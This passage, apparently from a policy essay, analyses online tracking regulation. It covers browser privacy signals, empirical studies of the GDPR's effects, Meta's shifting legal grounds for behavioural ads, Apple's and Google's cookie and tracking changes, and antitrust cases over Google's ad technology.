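Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany wanted an impact assessment first and thought three months was long enough to wait before asking again. The demand for an assessment was reasonable, since the Commission was proposing to change how a large industry earns money. But European institutions had had plenty of time to study the idea, since regulators had suggested using the browser sixteen years earlier and Parliament had pressed for a binding signal in the late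 2010s.

None of this is law yet. Parliament has more than 1,000 amendments to work through and plans to settle its position in February 2027, before negotiating with the Council. In October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) described Parliament's political camps as still far apart. Parliament could restore Article 88b, but the Council would have to agree.

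Regulators could also act without a new law. Zimmeck and colleagues think a GPC signal can already express a refusal or withdrawal of consent under the GDPR, and they want authorities to clarify when websites should treat it that way. The signal cannot express consent, because its designers built it for American opt-out laws. If the big browser makers build one version for everyone, many Europeans will soon have a GPC setting too, and European authorities will have to decide what the signal means.

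### Legal force made the difference

Do Not Track failed, but a comparison with the other attempts suggests that its architecture was not the reason. Google, however, told the Commission that Article 88b would tie the Omnibus to a "proven-failed architecture", in a reply quoted in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* (Heer, 2026).

| Attempt | Must websites obey? | Must browsers offer it? | Result |
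|---|---|---|---|
| P3P, early 2000s | No | No | Abandoned |
| Do Not Track, 2009–2019 | No | No | Advertisers largely ignored it |
| Global Privacy Control, since 2020 | Yes, in California since 2021 and later in four other states | Yes, in California from 2027 | Penalties for violations; at least 385,000 websites |
| German consent managers, since 2025 | No | No | One certified service |
| Article 88b, proposed 2025 | Yes, except media services | Yes, except smaller companies | Removed by the Council; Parliament undecided |

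GPC and Do Not Track differ only slightly in their technology, and none of the differences would have stopped a company from ignoring GPC. Companies could generally ignore Do Not Track without risk, but Sephora paid $1.2 million for ignoring GPC.

GPC came a decade after Do Not Track, when people knew more about tracking, so timing might explain some of its success. But Germany's consent managers came later still, had no legal force, and achieved almost nothing. The comparison is imperfect because they were also separate services that people had to seek out.

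Legal force would not have made every design work. P3P relied on websites writing complicated descriptions of themselves, and a law requiring them might mostly have produced bad ones. California required websites to honor the signal, but this reached few people while the main browsers left the signal out, so the state needed a second law covering browsers. It could make these changes because regulators had the power to add the signal to the original act and legislators were willing to return to the subject. This fits the claim that timing matters less than whether a rule is binding and can be revised.

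### Are companies defending the banner or the tracking?

The Interactive Advertising Bureau fought opt-in consent in 2001, but in 2026 its European association asked lawmakers to reconsider the article that could have replaced most consent banners. Google, which France had fined over its banners, wrote that year that "we must also recognise the value such banners provide".

This is partly rule lock-in. IAB Europe and the companies that sell cookie banners have a stake in the existing system, and Schöttle and Calabro expect many websites to find it cheaper to keep something close to what they have.

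But nearly all of the loss that Google's paper projects comes from more people refusing consent, and very little from the cost of replacing banners. A company that only wanted to keep its existing consent system would have little reason to object to a signal that left consent rates unchanged. PPC Land also reports that Alliance Digitale, a French advertising association, wanted to delete the part of Article 88a that required one-click refusal and a six-month wait before asking again. That provision would have kept banners but made refusing easier.

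The industry's view of consent rules has therefore changed more than its aim. Advertisers opposed opt-in consent in 2001 because it threatened tracking. By 2026 they had learned to obtain consent through banners, and an easier way to refuse was the greater threat. This is better evidence of practice lock-in, because companies that depend on tracking are defending whichever available rule allows the most of it. The old rule did help them, though, because governments could much more easily agree to keep an existing privacy law than to permit tracking without consent.

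## What the GDPR changed in an established tracking market

The GDPR regulated online tracking strictly but late. Lawmakers adopted it in April 2016 and gave companies until May 25, 2018, to comply. It covered any company in the world that targeted people in the EU, counted cookie identifiers as personal data and set large fines for violations. By then, Google and Facebook received more than half of the world's spending on digital advertising. The law is therefore a good test of the claim that practices left unregulated become too hard to change.

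Economists have tried to measure the GDPR's benefits and harms, but its reach makes it hard to compare websites covered by the law with similar ones that were not. An American site with European readers had to comply too, and some companies changed their sites for everyone. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that even sites aimed at audiences outside Europe reduced their connections to third-party technology companies. Each study therefore needed a substitute for an unaffected comparison group, and some substitutes are much better than others.

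### Websites dropped trackers, then added them back

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) counted the outside vendors that websites used for services such as advertising, audience measurement and hosting. The sample combined the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world as a whole, or about 27,000 sites after duplicates were removed. Software opened each home page through a French connection and recorded every vendor that the browser contacted, once just before the GDPR deadline and 13 more times by early December. The study compares the same sites before and after the deadline, without a control group.

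A week after the GDPR deadline, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down about 15% from 14.5. Advertising vendors fell by 24%. About three quarters of the overall drop came within days of the deadline, so it is hard to attribute the drop to anything except the law.

By the end of the year, the average number of vendors per site was back where it had started. But vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year, and Johnson and colleagues calculate that at that rate the average site would have had about 15 vendors by December without the law. Using their model, they estimate the actual number at about 14.6, so by this rough comparison the law was still reducing the average by less than half a vendor. Advertising vendors, which regulators had criticized most, remained 6% below their earlier level.

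The study also tested whether the large vendors had gained market share at the expense of the small ones. It used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares. Four companies with 25% each give 4 × 25², or 2,500. If one of them grows to 40% and the others shrink to 20% each, the index rises to 2,800. If every company loses the same percentage of its customers, the index doesn't change.

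A week after the deadline, the concentration index had risen by 17% for all vendors and by 25% for advertising vendors, from 348 to 436. These values are low for a market that Google dominates, partly because the study measured each vendor's share by the number of sites using it, not by revenue, and most sites with ads use several vendors. The change is therefore more informative than the level. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival before the deadline and then dropped one kept Google 98.9% of the time. Among vendors that Google and Facebook did not own, concentration fell slightly.

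Websites seem to have caused this by choosing larger vendors, rather than users by trusting familiar names when they gave consent, because concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without a consent tool. Websites may have chosen a large vendor because its product was better or because it looked legally safer. Like the fall in vendors, the overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, although advertising was still 6% more concentrated than before.

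### The people who disappeared from the data

Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, had a better comparison group. They obtained records from a company that places ads on many of the world's largest travel booking sites. When someone searches for a flight on one site, the company predicts whether they will buy there and, if a sale looks unlikely, shows them ads for competing sites. The company recognizes people by a cookie, so anyone who refuses the cookie disappears from its records and sees none of its ads.

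Travel companies usually run a separate website for each country, and most of the companies that could be checked had changed only their European sites. The study could therefore compare Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain with the United States, Canada and Russia from mid-April to late July 2018. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any gap that opened between them after May 25 was an effect of the GDPR.

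The number of cookies the company saw in Europe fell by about 12.5% relative to the other countries. This differs from the share of people who refused. Some of the sites had not begun asking for consent, which lowers the figure. But anyone who regularly deleted cookies had been counted as a new visitor each time, so one refusal could remove several cookies, which raises the figure.

The visitors who remained were easier to track. Before the law, about 6% of the cookies seen on European sites in a given week appeared again four weeks later. After it, that share rose by roughly a twelfth. Advertisers also raised their bids for these visitors by about 12%.

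Aridor and colleagues think the main reason is that some people who had been deleting or blocking cookies switched to refusing them. Suppose five people click on an ad and three of them buy a ticket, but one of the buyers blocks cookies, so the advertiser can't connect that purchase to the click. The advertiser sees two sales from five clicks, or 40%. If that buyer instead refuses tracking and never sees the ad, the advertiser sees two sales from four clicks, or 50%. The ad looks more valuable, although nobody shops differently.

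The higher bids partly offset a 13.5% fall in clicks. The best estimate is that the company's advertising revenue fell by around 15%, but this is too imprecise to rule out no loss. The result suggests that an opt-in rule need not ruin a business that depends on tracking, at least when most visitors stay in the data, though it doesn't prove that the law cost the company nothing.

It also suggests that people who refused tracking gained privacy but, as a side effect, made those who accepted easier to track. The data no longer included the false trails left by people who deleted their cookies.

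### Why a fall in recorded traffic can be good news

The same disappearance complicates any study that relies on companies' own records. In *Regulating Privacy Online* (2024), Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver used data on 1,084 companies from Adobe's analytics service, which websites use to count visits and sales. After the deadline, recorded page views by EU users and recorded revenue both fell by 12%. As a check, they compared 2018 with the same weeks of 2017 to allow for seasonal changes, and found a fall of about 11% in page views at online shops.

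After the GDPR, European websites could record an eighth less business without losing any, because analytics services may not count visitors who refuse their cookies. Suppose 100 people visit a shoe shop's website and 12 of them refuse analytics cookies. The analytics service records 88 visitors, but all 100 may still have looked at the shoes, and the shop has the money from everyone who bought a pair. In this case, the recorded loss comes from visitors refusing to be tracked, which lawmakers wanted them to be able to do.

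Real activity can also fall, because a shop that can't target its ads as well may attract fewer visitors, and a banner may drive some people away. Writing for SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, Goldberg described two extremes: the law gave people privacy if only the recording changed, but it hurt the online economy and did little for privacy if real activity fell and companies recorded as much as ever. The 12% figure combines both kinds of change, so the study tries to separate them, and quoting the figure as lost sales probably overstates the harm.

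The vendor counts don't have this problem, because the researchers' own software made the visits. But the software never clicked on a banner, so it recorded only the vendors that a site loaded before getting any consent.

### Did the law kill a third of Android apps?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Between late 2017 and the end of 2018, the number of available apps fell by about a third from 2.8 million. The rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47% after the GDPR took effect.

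The apps that left had few users, accounting for about 3% of the market. The new apps that were never released matter more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. From this decline, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third. Their model assumes that the GDPR caused the whole decline in new apps and that the decline would last.

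Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no control group. In the year after the deadline, 42% of apps by EU developers left the store. In six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Israel, the figure ranged from 38% to 50%. The researchers take these similar rates as a sign that the law affected developers everywhere, but the rates would also be similar if the cause had nothing to do with Europe.

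Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed Google's cleanup of its app store as such a cause. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and its 2018 cleanup was the first big one in the store's ten-year history. The number of apps dropped by more than 116,000 on a single day in March, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about 3% of its apps between the second and third quarters of 2018.

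This objection to the figure for apps that left is convincing. Janßen and colleagues point out that apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location, were almost twice as likely to leave as others. But Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so either the GDPR or Google's removals could explain this pattern.

The objection is weaker for new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's cleanup could not have caused. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said that because of the law they had decided not to release an app they had already built. So the GDPR probably discouraged some new apps, but how many is uncertain, since the decline had begun before May 2018 and other changes in the industry could have affected both stores.

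The apps that people kept using did not become much more private. According to *Before and after GDPR* (2021), the average app in Britain's Play Store contained about as many trackers after the law as before, and the same few companies dominated. In both periods, about 15% of apps contained trackers from more than ten companies.

### What newer research adds

Later studies found a real but modest effect on websites. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compares European publishers with others and finds about 15% fewer trackers on the European sites than would be expected without the law. Trackers kept increasing on both groups of sites, but much more slowly on the European ones. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss an effect like this, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the rebound of late 2018.

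The same study differs from Johnson and colleagues on which companies lost out. It finds that sites removed about two trackers each from companies with large market shares and almost none from small ones, and that concentration did not rise. The two results may be compatible. The rise in concentration that Johnson and colleagues measured was largest in the first week and had mostly disappeared within seven months, so a study of average effects over a longer period could easily miss it. But the question is still open. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, concludes that the GDPR may have increased concentration, and that it left the overall structure of the tracking business largely unchanged.

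Before the GDPR took effect, some forecasters expected annual advertising revenue to fall by as much as 17%. The American Marketing Association's *How GDPR Changed the Game for Display Advertising* (2025) summarizes a study that compared ads shown to EU and non-EU users for five weeks before and after the law took effect. The study found moderate declines in measures such as clicks and the prices advertisers bid, and suggests that matching ads to the page's content can reduce the loss.

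Most websites made the cheaper changes and kept the same business model, so the law's immediate costs were much smaller than the industry had feared and its benefits smaller than privacy advocates had hoped.

### Meta's four legal grounds

The history of Meta (called Facebook until 2021) helps explain why the business model survived in a way that averages over thousands of websites can't. The dispute that began with one complaint on the first day of the GDPR covered almost every argument a company could make for behavioral advertising.

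The GDPR allows a company to use personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds. The three that matter here are consent, contract and legitimate interest. Contract applies when the company needs the data to provide what the person signed up for, as a shop needs an address to deliver a parcel. Legitimate interest lets a company use data for its own purposes, such as preventing fraud, unless the person's rights and interests outweigh them.

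Just before the GDPR took effect, Facebook rewrote its terms of service so that personalized ads became part of the service it promised its users. Facebook's position was that it then didn't need consent for the ads, because showing them was part of carrying out a contract. Users who didn't accept the new terms could not keep using their accounts. On May 25, 2018, the privacy group noyb filed complaints on behalf of Facebook and Instagram users, arguing that this amounted to forced consent.

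The complaints went to Facebook's main regulator under the GDPR, Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In 2021 the commission proposed to accept the contract argument. Regulators in other countries objected, and in December 2022 the European Data Protection Board, on which all these regulators sit, overruled it. The Irish regulator announced fines totaling €390 million in January 2023 and gave Meta three months to comply.

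| Legal ground | Meta relied on it | What ended it or forced a change |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | May 2018 to April 2023 | Irish decisions of January 2023, after the European board overruled the regulator |
| Legitimate interest | April to November 2023 | Court of Justice ruling of July 2023, then a ban that began in Norway |
| Consent, with a paid subscription as the alternative | From November 2023 | Commission decision of April 2025 under a different law |
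| Consent, with less personalized ads as a free alternative | Added in November 2024, revised from January 2026 | |

In April 2023 Meta switched its legal basis to legitimate interest, which for a few months let it continue showing behavioral ads by default to people who did not object. On July 4 the European Court of Justice ruled in a case over a 2019 order from Germany's competition authority, which had told Facebook to stop combining data from different sources without consent. The judges doubted that personalized content was indispensable to a social network, as Meta's contract argument required. They also held that users of a free service could not reasonably expect it to use their data for personalized ads without their consent, so Meta's interest in advertising did not outweigh their rights.

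That left consent. Norway's regulator temporarily banned the ads that same month and then began fining Meta daily, and in October the European board extended the ban to the European Economic Area. In November 2023 Meta started asking its European users to either agree to behavioral ads or pay about €10 a month on the web, and more on a phone, to see no ads.

This model is known as "pay or consent". In the July ruling, the judges had written that people who refuse consent must be offered an equivalent alternative, if necessary for an appropriate fee, and Meta took this as permission to charge. Critics replied that charging more than €100 a year undermines the right to privacy. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised that large platforms would in most cases not get valid consent if they only let users choose between paying and consenting.

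The decision that forced Meta to go further came under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law whose special duties for the largest platforms have bound Meta since March 2024. Under one of these duties, a platform that wants to combine people's data across its services must get their consent and offer those who refuse a less personalized but equivalent version. In April 2025 the European Commission found that the choice Meta gave users between paying and consenting broke this rule, and it fined Meta €200 million. The fine covered the months before November 2024, when Meta cut the subscription price and added a free version with less personalized ads.

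The Commission was not satisfied with that version either, and in June 2025 it warned Meta of further penalties. In December, Meta promised to let people choose between sharing all their data to see fully personalized ads and sharing less to see ads with more limited personalization, according to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025). Meta was to introduce these options in January 2026. The Commission acknowledged the promise but did not say that it satisfied the law, and it planned to collect evidence on how many people chose each option.

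How long all this took depends on what counts as a change:

- From the first complaints to the decision that rejected the contract argument: four years and seven months.
- To the day when Meta first asked people for consent to behavioral ads under the new law: nearly five and a half years.
- To the revised choice of January 2026: more than seven and a half years.

The second figure is probably the fairest measure, since the complaints were about the lack of a real choice and Meta's users first got some kind of choice at that point. Meta did not have to change anything about the ads until April 2023.

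### A weak law or weak enforcement?

The GDPR may have come too late to do more. By 2018 the budgets of websites and platforms depended on behavioral advertising. Ads without cookies sell for much less, and Johnson and colleagues note that strict compliance would have been expensive even compared with the largest possible fines. A company in that position will try every legal ground before it gives up the practice, as Meta did, and it can afford the lawyers to do so.

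A detail in the vendor study supports this. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than sites whose visitors were mostly European. The fines depend on a company's worldwide revenue, so a site with mostly American readers risked a large fine to serve a few Europeans. Sites that depended on European readers had more to lose by cutting vendors.

Another reading is that the law was strong enough but regulators failed to apply it. The timing of the drop in vendors is good evidence for this. Websites cut back within days of the deadline, before anyone had fined them, so many could drop vendors quickly when they believed the law might be enforced. Then no penalties came, and the vendors returned. In a survey by the European board, 21 of 30 national authorities said they did not have enough staff, money and technical resources. France issued the first large fines over cookies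 in December 2020, two and a half years after the deadline.

On the day it complained about Facebook, noyb also complained to the French regulator about how Google obtained consent for personalized ads on Android phones. The French regulator could decide the case itself because Google's Irish office did not yet control the data in question. It fined Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months later. The legal questions in the two cases were not identical, and a fine does not by itself change a company's practice. But the two companies' tracking businesses were equally well established, so entrenchment can't explain why the Google decision took eight months and the Facebook decision took 55.

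On the whole the second reading explains the delay better, but lawmakers were more to blame than it suggests, because they also designed the enforcement. They gave cross-border cases to the regulator in the country where a company has its headquarters, and other regulators could overrule it only at the end of a long procedure. They also left it unclear which legal grounds could justify behavioral advertising, which the courts did not settle until 2023. A law that required consent for it would have avoided the first two rounds.

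The Digital Markets Act differed on both points. It states when a large platform needs consent, and the Commission enforces it directly. After the duties began to apply to Meta, the fine took 13 months and the revised choice took 22. The new law doesn't fully explain this speed, because the Commission could also draw on the 2023 judgment and five years of argument by others. But the law came later than the GDPR, when the practice was more entrenched, and still produced a faster result. This is evidence against the idea that lateness was the GDPR's main problem.

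Practice lock-in did have an effect, though a less direct one. It gave Meta a reason to spend years defending each position, and with so much revenue at stake, Meta had more to gain from every weakness in the procedure. A company with a small advertising business might have given in after the Irish regulator's first letter.

### Would an earlier law have favored large companies less?

When websites dropped vendors in May 2018, they could still rely on Google, whose advertising platform was already on 78% of the sites that Johnson and colleagues examined. In 2002, when the EU passed its first cookie rule, neither Google nor Facebook had an established position in tracking that a strict rule could have strengthened.

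An early law might still have entrenched DoubleClick, which already dominated the business in 2000 along with a few other networks. The pressures that helped Google in 2018 would have existed then too. A website that has to answer for its vendors will prefer one it has heard of, and a large company can bear the cost of legal advice more easily than a small one.

Requiring consent for tracking across sites from the start could also have encouraged a different kind of giant. Rules on sharing data between companies are hardest on businesses that, like the travel advertiser, observe people only through other companies' websites. A company that runs its own search engine or social network can learn a lot about people without buying data from anyone, so an early consent rule might have led investors to fund such services even sooner.

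Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by restricting what a large company does with data from its own services, as the Digital Markets Act attempts to do. They could have done this in 2002, but few people then would have known which companies to restrict. The strongest argument for acting earlier is that small networks would have had time to build their businesses around the rule. Instead, they had two years, until 2018, to change their existing businesses, while competing against companies that could wait for the courts to rule.

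## Apple, Google and the attempt to remove third-party cookies

By 2007 it was easier to tell which companies a regulator might need to restrict. That April, Google agreed to pay $3.1 billion for DoubleClick, the leading supplier of ad servers, the software websites use to decide which ad fills each space. An ad server usually gives priority to ads the site has sold directly and offers the leftover space to outside networks. Google dominated search advertising and ran AdSense, a leading network for that leftover space.

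The FTC cleared the deal in December 2007 by a vote of four to one. *Statement of Federal Trade Commission Concerning Google/DoubleClick*, which gives the majority's reasons, considers several ways the merger could have harmed competition. Google might make websites use AdSense if they wanted DoubleClick's ad server, which is known as tying. It might adjust the ad server to favor its own network. Or the merged company might attract so many advertisers and websites that the whole market "tipped" to it. The majority rejected all of these, mainly because it thought DoubleClick couldn't coerce anyone. Prices for ad serving had been falling, and some customers who didn't want to deal with Google had already switched suppliers. The commissioners promised to watch the market and to "act quickly" if Google engaged in unlawful tying.

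In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, Harbour objected that the majority had relied on the companies' own account of what they would do with their data. She explained that Google and DoubleClick each had a cookie in most people's browsers, each linked to an IP address. If someone searched on Google and visited a site with DoubleClick ads from the same IP address, the merged company could match the two cookies, and the match would still hold if the address later changed. Harbour asked why Google would pay billions for DoubleClick if it didn't intend to combine the data this way.

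In 2016 Google changed its privacy policy so that it could combine DoubleClick's browsing records with the personal information in people's Google accounts. DoubleClick had shelved a similar plan in 2000 after a few weeks of public pressure.

Neither the majority nor Harbour discussed whether Google might make a browser. Google launched Chrome in September 2008, nine months after the vote. *Google's Chrome Antitrust Paradox* (Munir, Kollnig and colleagues, 2024) puts Chrome's market share at more than 63%. The company that earned the most from online advertising could now also switch off third-party cookies for most of the web's users.

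### Safari changes the default

Apple had less to lose, and its browser, Safari, refused most new third-party cookies from its release in 2003. This made it the closest thing to the default proposed in 1997. But Safari made two exceptions. A company could still use its cookies on other sites if the person had visited its own site directly, and a third party could set a new cookie if the person had submitted a form from that company. Google exploited the second exception by placing in its ads an invisible form that the browser submitted automatically. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle an FTC complaint that it had misled Safari users about tracking.

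Apple closed these gaps in stages. In 2017 it introduced Intelligent Tracking Prevention, which identified companies that appeared to follow people across sites and restricted their cookies. Six advertising trade groups protested that this would sabotage the economic model of the internet. Criteo, a French company that specialized in showing people ads for products they had already looked at, forecast that the change would leave its 2018 net revenue about 22% below its earlier plans. In March 2020 Safari began blocking all third-party cookies by default.

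The web kept working for Safari's users after Apple blocked third-party cookies, which counts against the idea that these cookies had become too costly to remove. But advertisers could shift some of their spending to Chrome, where tracking continued, so blocking the cookies in every browser at once would have been a harder test.

### Apple asks iPhone users for permission

Cookies matter less in phone apps, which are separate programs and don't share a browser. Apple gave advertisers a substitute in 2012, an advertising identifier that was the same in every app on a phone. Advertising networks could use it to follow a person from app to app, much as they used cookies on websites. People could opt out in the phone's settings, but most left the identifier on.

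App Tracking Transparency, which Apple introduced in April 2021, reversed this default:

1. An app that wants to track someone across other companies' apps and websites has to ask the phone to display a standard question.
2. The person chooses "Allow" or "Ask App Not to Track".
3. Unless the person allows tracking, the phone gives the app a row of zeros in place of the identifier.

Apple's rules also forbid an app from tracking people by other means after they refuse, but the phone can't fully enforce this. Although withholding the identifier made tracking harder, Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change and found about as many tracking tools in them as before. Nine apps used a shared identifier that a company's servers worked out from features of the phone.

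Estimates of how many people agree to tracking vary widely. Flurry, an analytics company, reported that only 4% of American users allowed it in the first weeks, while AppsFlyer, which measures mobile advertising, later put the figure at 46%. Flurry included people whose apps had never asked them, whereas AppsFlyer counted only those who had seen the question. Google estimated that 78% refuse, which would mean 22% agree. By any of these estimates, far fewer people could be tracked than when the identifier was on by default.

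Meta told investors in February 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. Its revenue fell by about 1% in 2022, but a weaker economy and competition from TikTok also hurt it, so the fall doesn't measure Apple's effect precisely. Revenue grew by 16% in 2023 as Meta rebuilt its systems to rely more on prediction and less on tracking individuals. Smaller businesses had fewer ways to adapt. Guy Aridor and colleagues found that online shops that depended heavily on Meta's ads lost sales relative to shops that depended on them less.

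Apple's own advertising business, which sells ads in the App Store, did well. The measurement company Branch estimated that Apple's share of iPhone app downloads from ads rose from 17% to 58% within a year. Apple didn't have to show the tracking question for these ads because it defined tracking as combining data from different companies, and it used only its own data.

France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the prompt's design in March 2025, and Italy's fined it €98.6 million that December. Apple's prompt didn't give people enough information for valid consent under the GDPR, so other companies' apps also had to show their own consent notice. Someone who wanted to allow tracking had to agree twice, while one refusal was enough to prevent it. Both authorities accepted that Apple could try to protect people's privacy, but they considered this burden disproportionate.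 The French authority also criticized Apple for treating its own apps more leniently.

Apple could have addressed much of this criticism with a single question that satisfied both sets of rules and applied to its own ads too. Instead, it warned in late 2025 that it might have to withdraw the feature in Europe. The fines made it riskier for a large company to change a default that its competitors relied on, though they weren't a reason to keep tracking on by default.

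### Google's plan for Chrome

In January 2020 Google announced that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years. The previous summer it had argued against blocking them, saying this would push companies toward fingerprinting and hurt publishers. In Google's experiment with 500 large publishers, removing the cookies cut ad revenue by an average of 52%. Google therefore proposed to build replacements first, in a project called the Privacy Sandbox.

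The replacements for third-party cookies moved part of the work of targeting from the advertising network to the browser. If a reader looked at an article about marathon training and then at running shoes, the browser, rather than the network, would record an interest in running.

- With **Topics**, the browser kept a list of the person's main interests each week, chosen from several hundred broad subjects. An advertising company could learn up to three of them, and one time in twenty the browser supplied a random subject instead. A network might learn that this person liked running, but not which article they had read.
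- With **Protected Audience**, the shoe shop asked the browser to remember the person's interest in its shoes. When the person returned to the newspaper, the browser ran an auction on their own device and could show the shop's ad without telling the network that the two visits came from the same person.
- **Attribution Reporting** told advertisers roughly how many sales their ads had led to, with delays and random errors to protect individuals.

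Google dropped an earlier version of Topics that sorted people into groups with similar browsing habits, after critics warned that the groups could reveal sensitive information or help identify someone. Google also repeatedly postponed its deadline for removing third-party cookies.

| Date | What Google announced or did |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Promised to remove third-party cookies within two years |
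| June 2021 | Postponed their removal to late 2023 |
| July 2022 | Postponed the start to the second half of 2024 |
| January 2024 | Blocked them for 1% of Chrome users as a test |
| April 2024 | Postponed their removal to 2025 |
| July 2024 | Decided to keep them and offer users a new choice |
| April 2025 | Dropped the new choice and kept the existing settings |
| October 2025 | Retired most of the Privacy Sandbox, including the three tools above |

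In the 2024 tests, Google reported that websites using its main ad-selling service lost 34% of their automated ad revenue in Chrome without cookies or replacements, and 20% with the replacements. Criteo estimated that publishers would lose 60% even with the replacements. Neither company was neutral, because Criteo's business depended on cross-site tracking and Google wanted its own tools to look useful. But even the 20% loss that Google reported was large for a newspaper.

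Chrome users can still block third-party cookies in the settings. Outside its private browsing mode, Chrome accepts them unless the user changes that.

### The regulators' bind

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into Google's plan to remove third-party cookies in January 2021. It worried that Google would take away a tool its rivals needed while keeping good substitutes for itself. Without the cookies, an independent ad network could no longer tell that a runner reading a newspaper's website had also visited a shoe shop's. Google would still know what the same person had searched for and watched on YouTube. Advertisers might then move their money to Google, leaving other websites with less income and fewer companies through which to sell their ad space.

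In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google, which said it would apply them worldwide. Google promised not to favor its own advertising products when designing replacements for third-party cookies, and to limit its use of personal data, including people's Chrome histories, once the cookies were gone. It also agreed not to remove the cookies until the CMA was satisfied that its competition concerns had been dealt with. An independent trustee monitored Google's compliance.

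Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wanted third-party cookies removed and said it was disappointed when Google dropped its plan to do so in July 2024. It was trying to end a form of tracking that another regulator had the power to make Google continue. Both had good reasons. Cross-site tracking harmed people's privacy, but by 2020 Google's rivals had built their businesses on it, and ending it threatened to give Google an even larger share of the market.

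The CMA was only one obstacle. Google first postponed the removal eight months before the commitments took effect, although it was already negotiating them. Its own advertising business also stood to lose money, and the replacements for cookies performed badly. The commitments never required Google to abandon the plan, and the CMA released Google from them in October 2025 because it was no longer pursuing the plan they covered.

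Munir and colleagues propose several remedies, ranging from rules on Chrome's conduct to a forced sale. An independent Chrome could have blocked third-party cookies by default, as Safari does, without strengthening an advertising business of its own. It would still have needed income, most likely from a search engine, probably Google, as with Safari and Firefox. But both browsers restrict third-party cookies, so such payments don't seem to prevent these restrictions. The US Justice Department asked for a sale of Chrome in a separate case about Google's search monopoly, and a judge refused in September 2025.

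### The court keeps Google's advertising business together

The Justice Department sued Google over its advertising technology in January 2023. On April 17, 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for the ad servers that websites use and the exchanges where they auction ad space. Her main finding was that Google had tied its ad server to its exchange, a risk the FTC had considered and dismissed in 2007. Publishers had testified that they had to use Google's ad server, DoubleClick, because only it gave them full access to Google's advertisers through its exchange, AdX (Kirkwood, *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*, 2026). AdX had nine times the market share of its closest rival, according to IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google, Judge Finds Search Giant Monopolizes* (2025).

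The government asked Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and later give up the ad server. She refused on September 2, 2026, and in an opinion released two weeks later called a breakup "neither realistic nor needed". She ordered changes to Google's conduct instead:

- AdX has to send live bids to competing ad servers, and both of Google's products have to work with Prebid, open-source software that lets websites collect bids from many exchanges at once.
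- Google may not bring back "Last Look", which let it see the best bid from other exchanges and offer slightly more.
- Google has to drop a rule that stopped websites from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for its rivals.
- Websites must be able to take their data to another ad server.

The Department of Justice (2026) called this substantial relief and said it was still considering its options. Montoya (2026) is more skeptical in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. She points out that the order lasts six years rather than the fifteen the government wanted, and that Google had repeatedly replaced one unfair tactic with another when customers complained. During the case, government lawyers warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect" (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026).

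Montoya's account of Judge Brinkema's reasons offers some of the best evidence of practice lock-in in the history of online advertising. Brinkema thought that separating the products would be too complex, and she didn't want to disrupt the market. Google had told the court that its exchange technology handled 55 million requests per second. In 2007 DoubleClick was still a separate company, and keeping it separate would have required no engineering. Brinkema's reasons besides lock-in were that the government had no committed buyer, that courts don't usually order sales in tying cases, and that AI might unsettle the market anyway.

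*DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in early October the two sides still disagreed about the wording of the judgment, including how soon Google must open AdX. Under Google's version, publishers outside the United States could wait up to two years. Google had said after the 2025 ruling that it would appeal the part it lost.

The European Commission reached a similar finding in September 2025 and fined Google €2.95 billion for favoring its own advertising services. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission thought only a sale of part of the business would end the conflict of interest. But the Commission let Google propose a solution first, and a year later it still hadn't decided whether to order a breakup (Euractiv, *Un an après, l'UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement*, 2026). Brinkema's ruling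 makes that decision harder, because Google runs largely the same systems on both continents.

### Should the FTC have blocked the merger?

The FTC didn't need to be certain in 2007 that the merger would harm competition, because the law prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". There were signs that this one would. Google had been testing its own ad server and stopped when it announced the deal. Harbour found it hard to believe that a company worth nearly $207 billion couldn't have turned the test product into a serious competitor. DoubleClick had recently opened an exchange that would have competed with AdSense. Even Jon Leibowitz, who voted with the majority, wrote separately that the deal raised "serious vertical competition issues", meaning problems that arise when one company controls successive stages of a business, according to the FTC.

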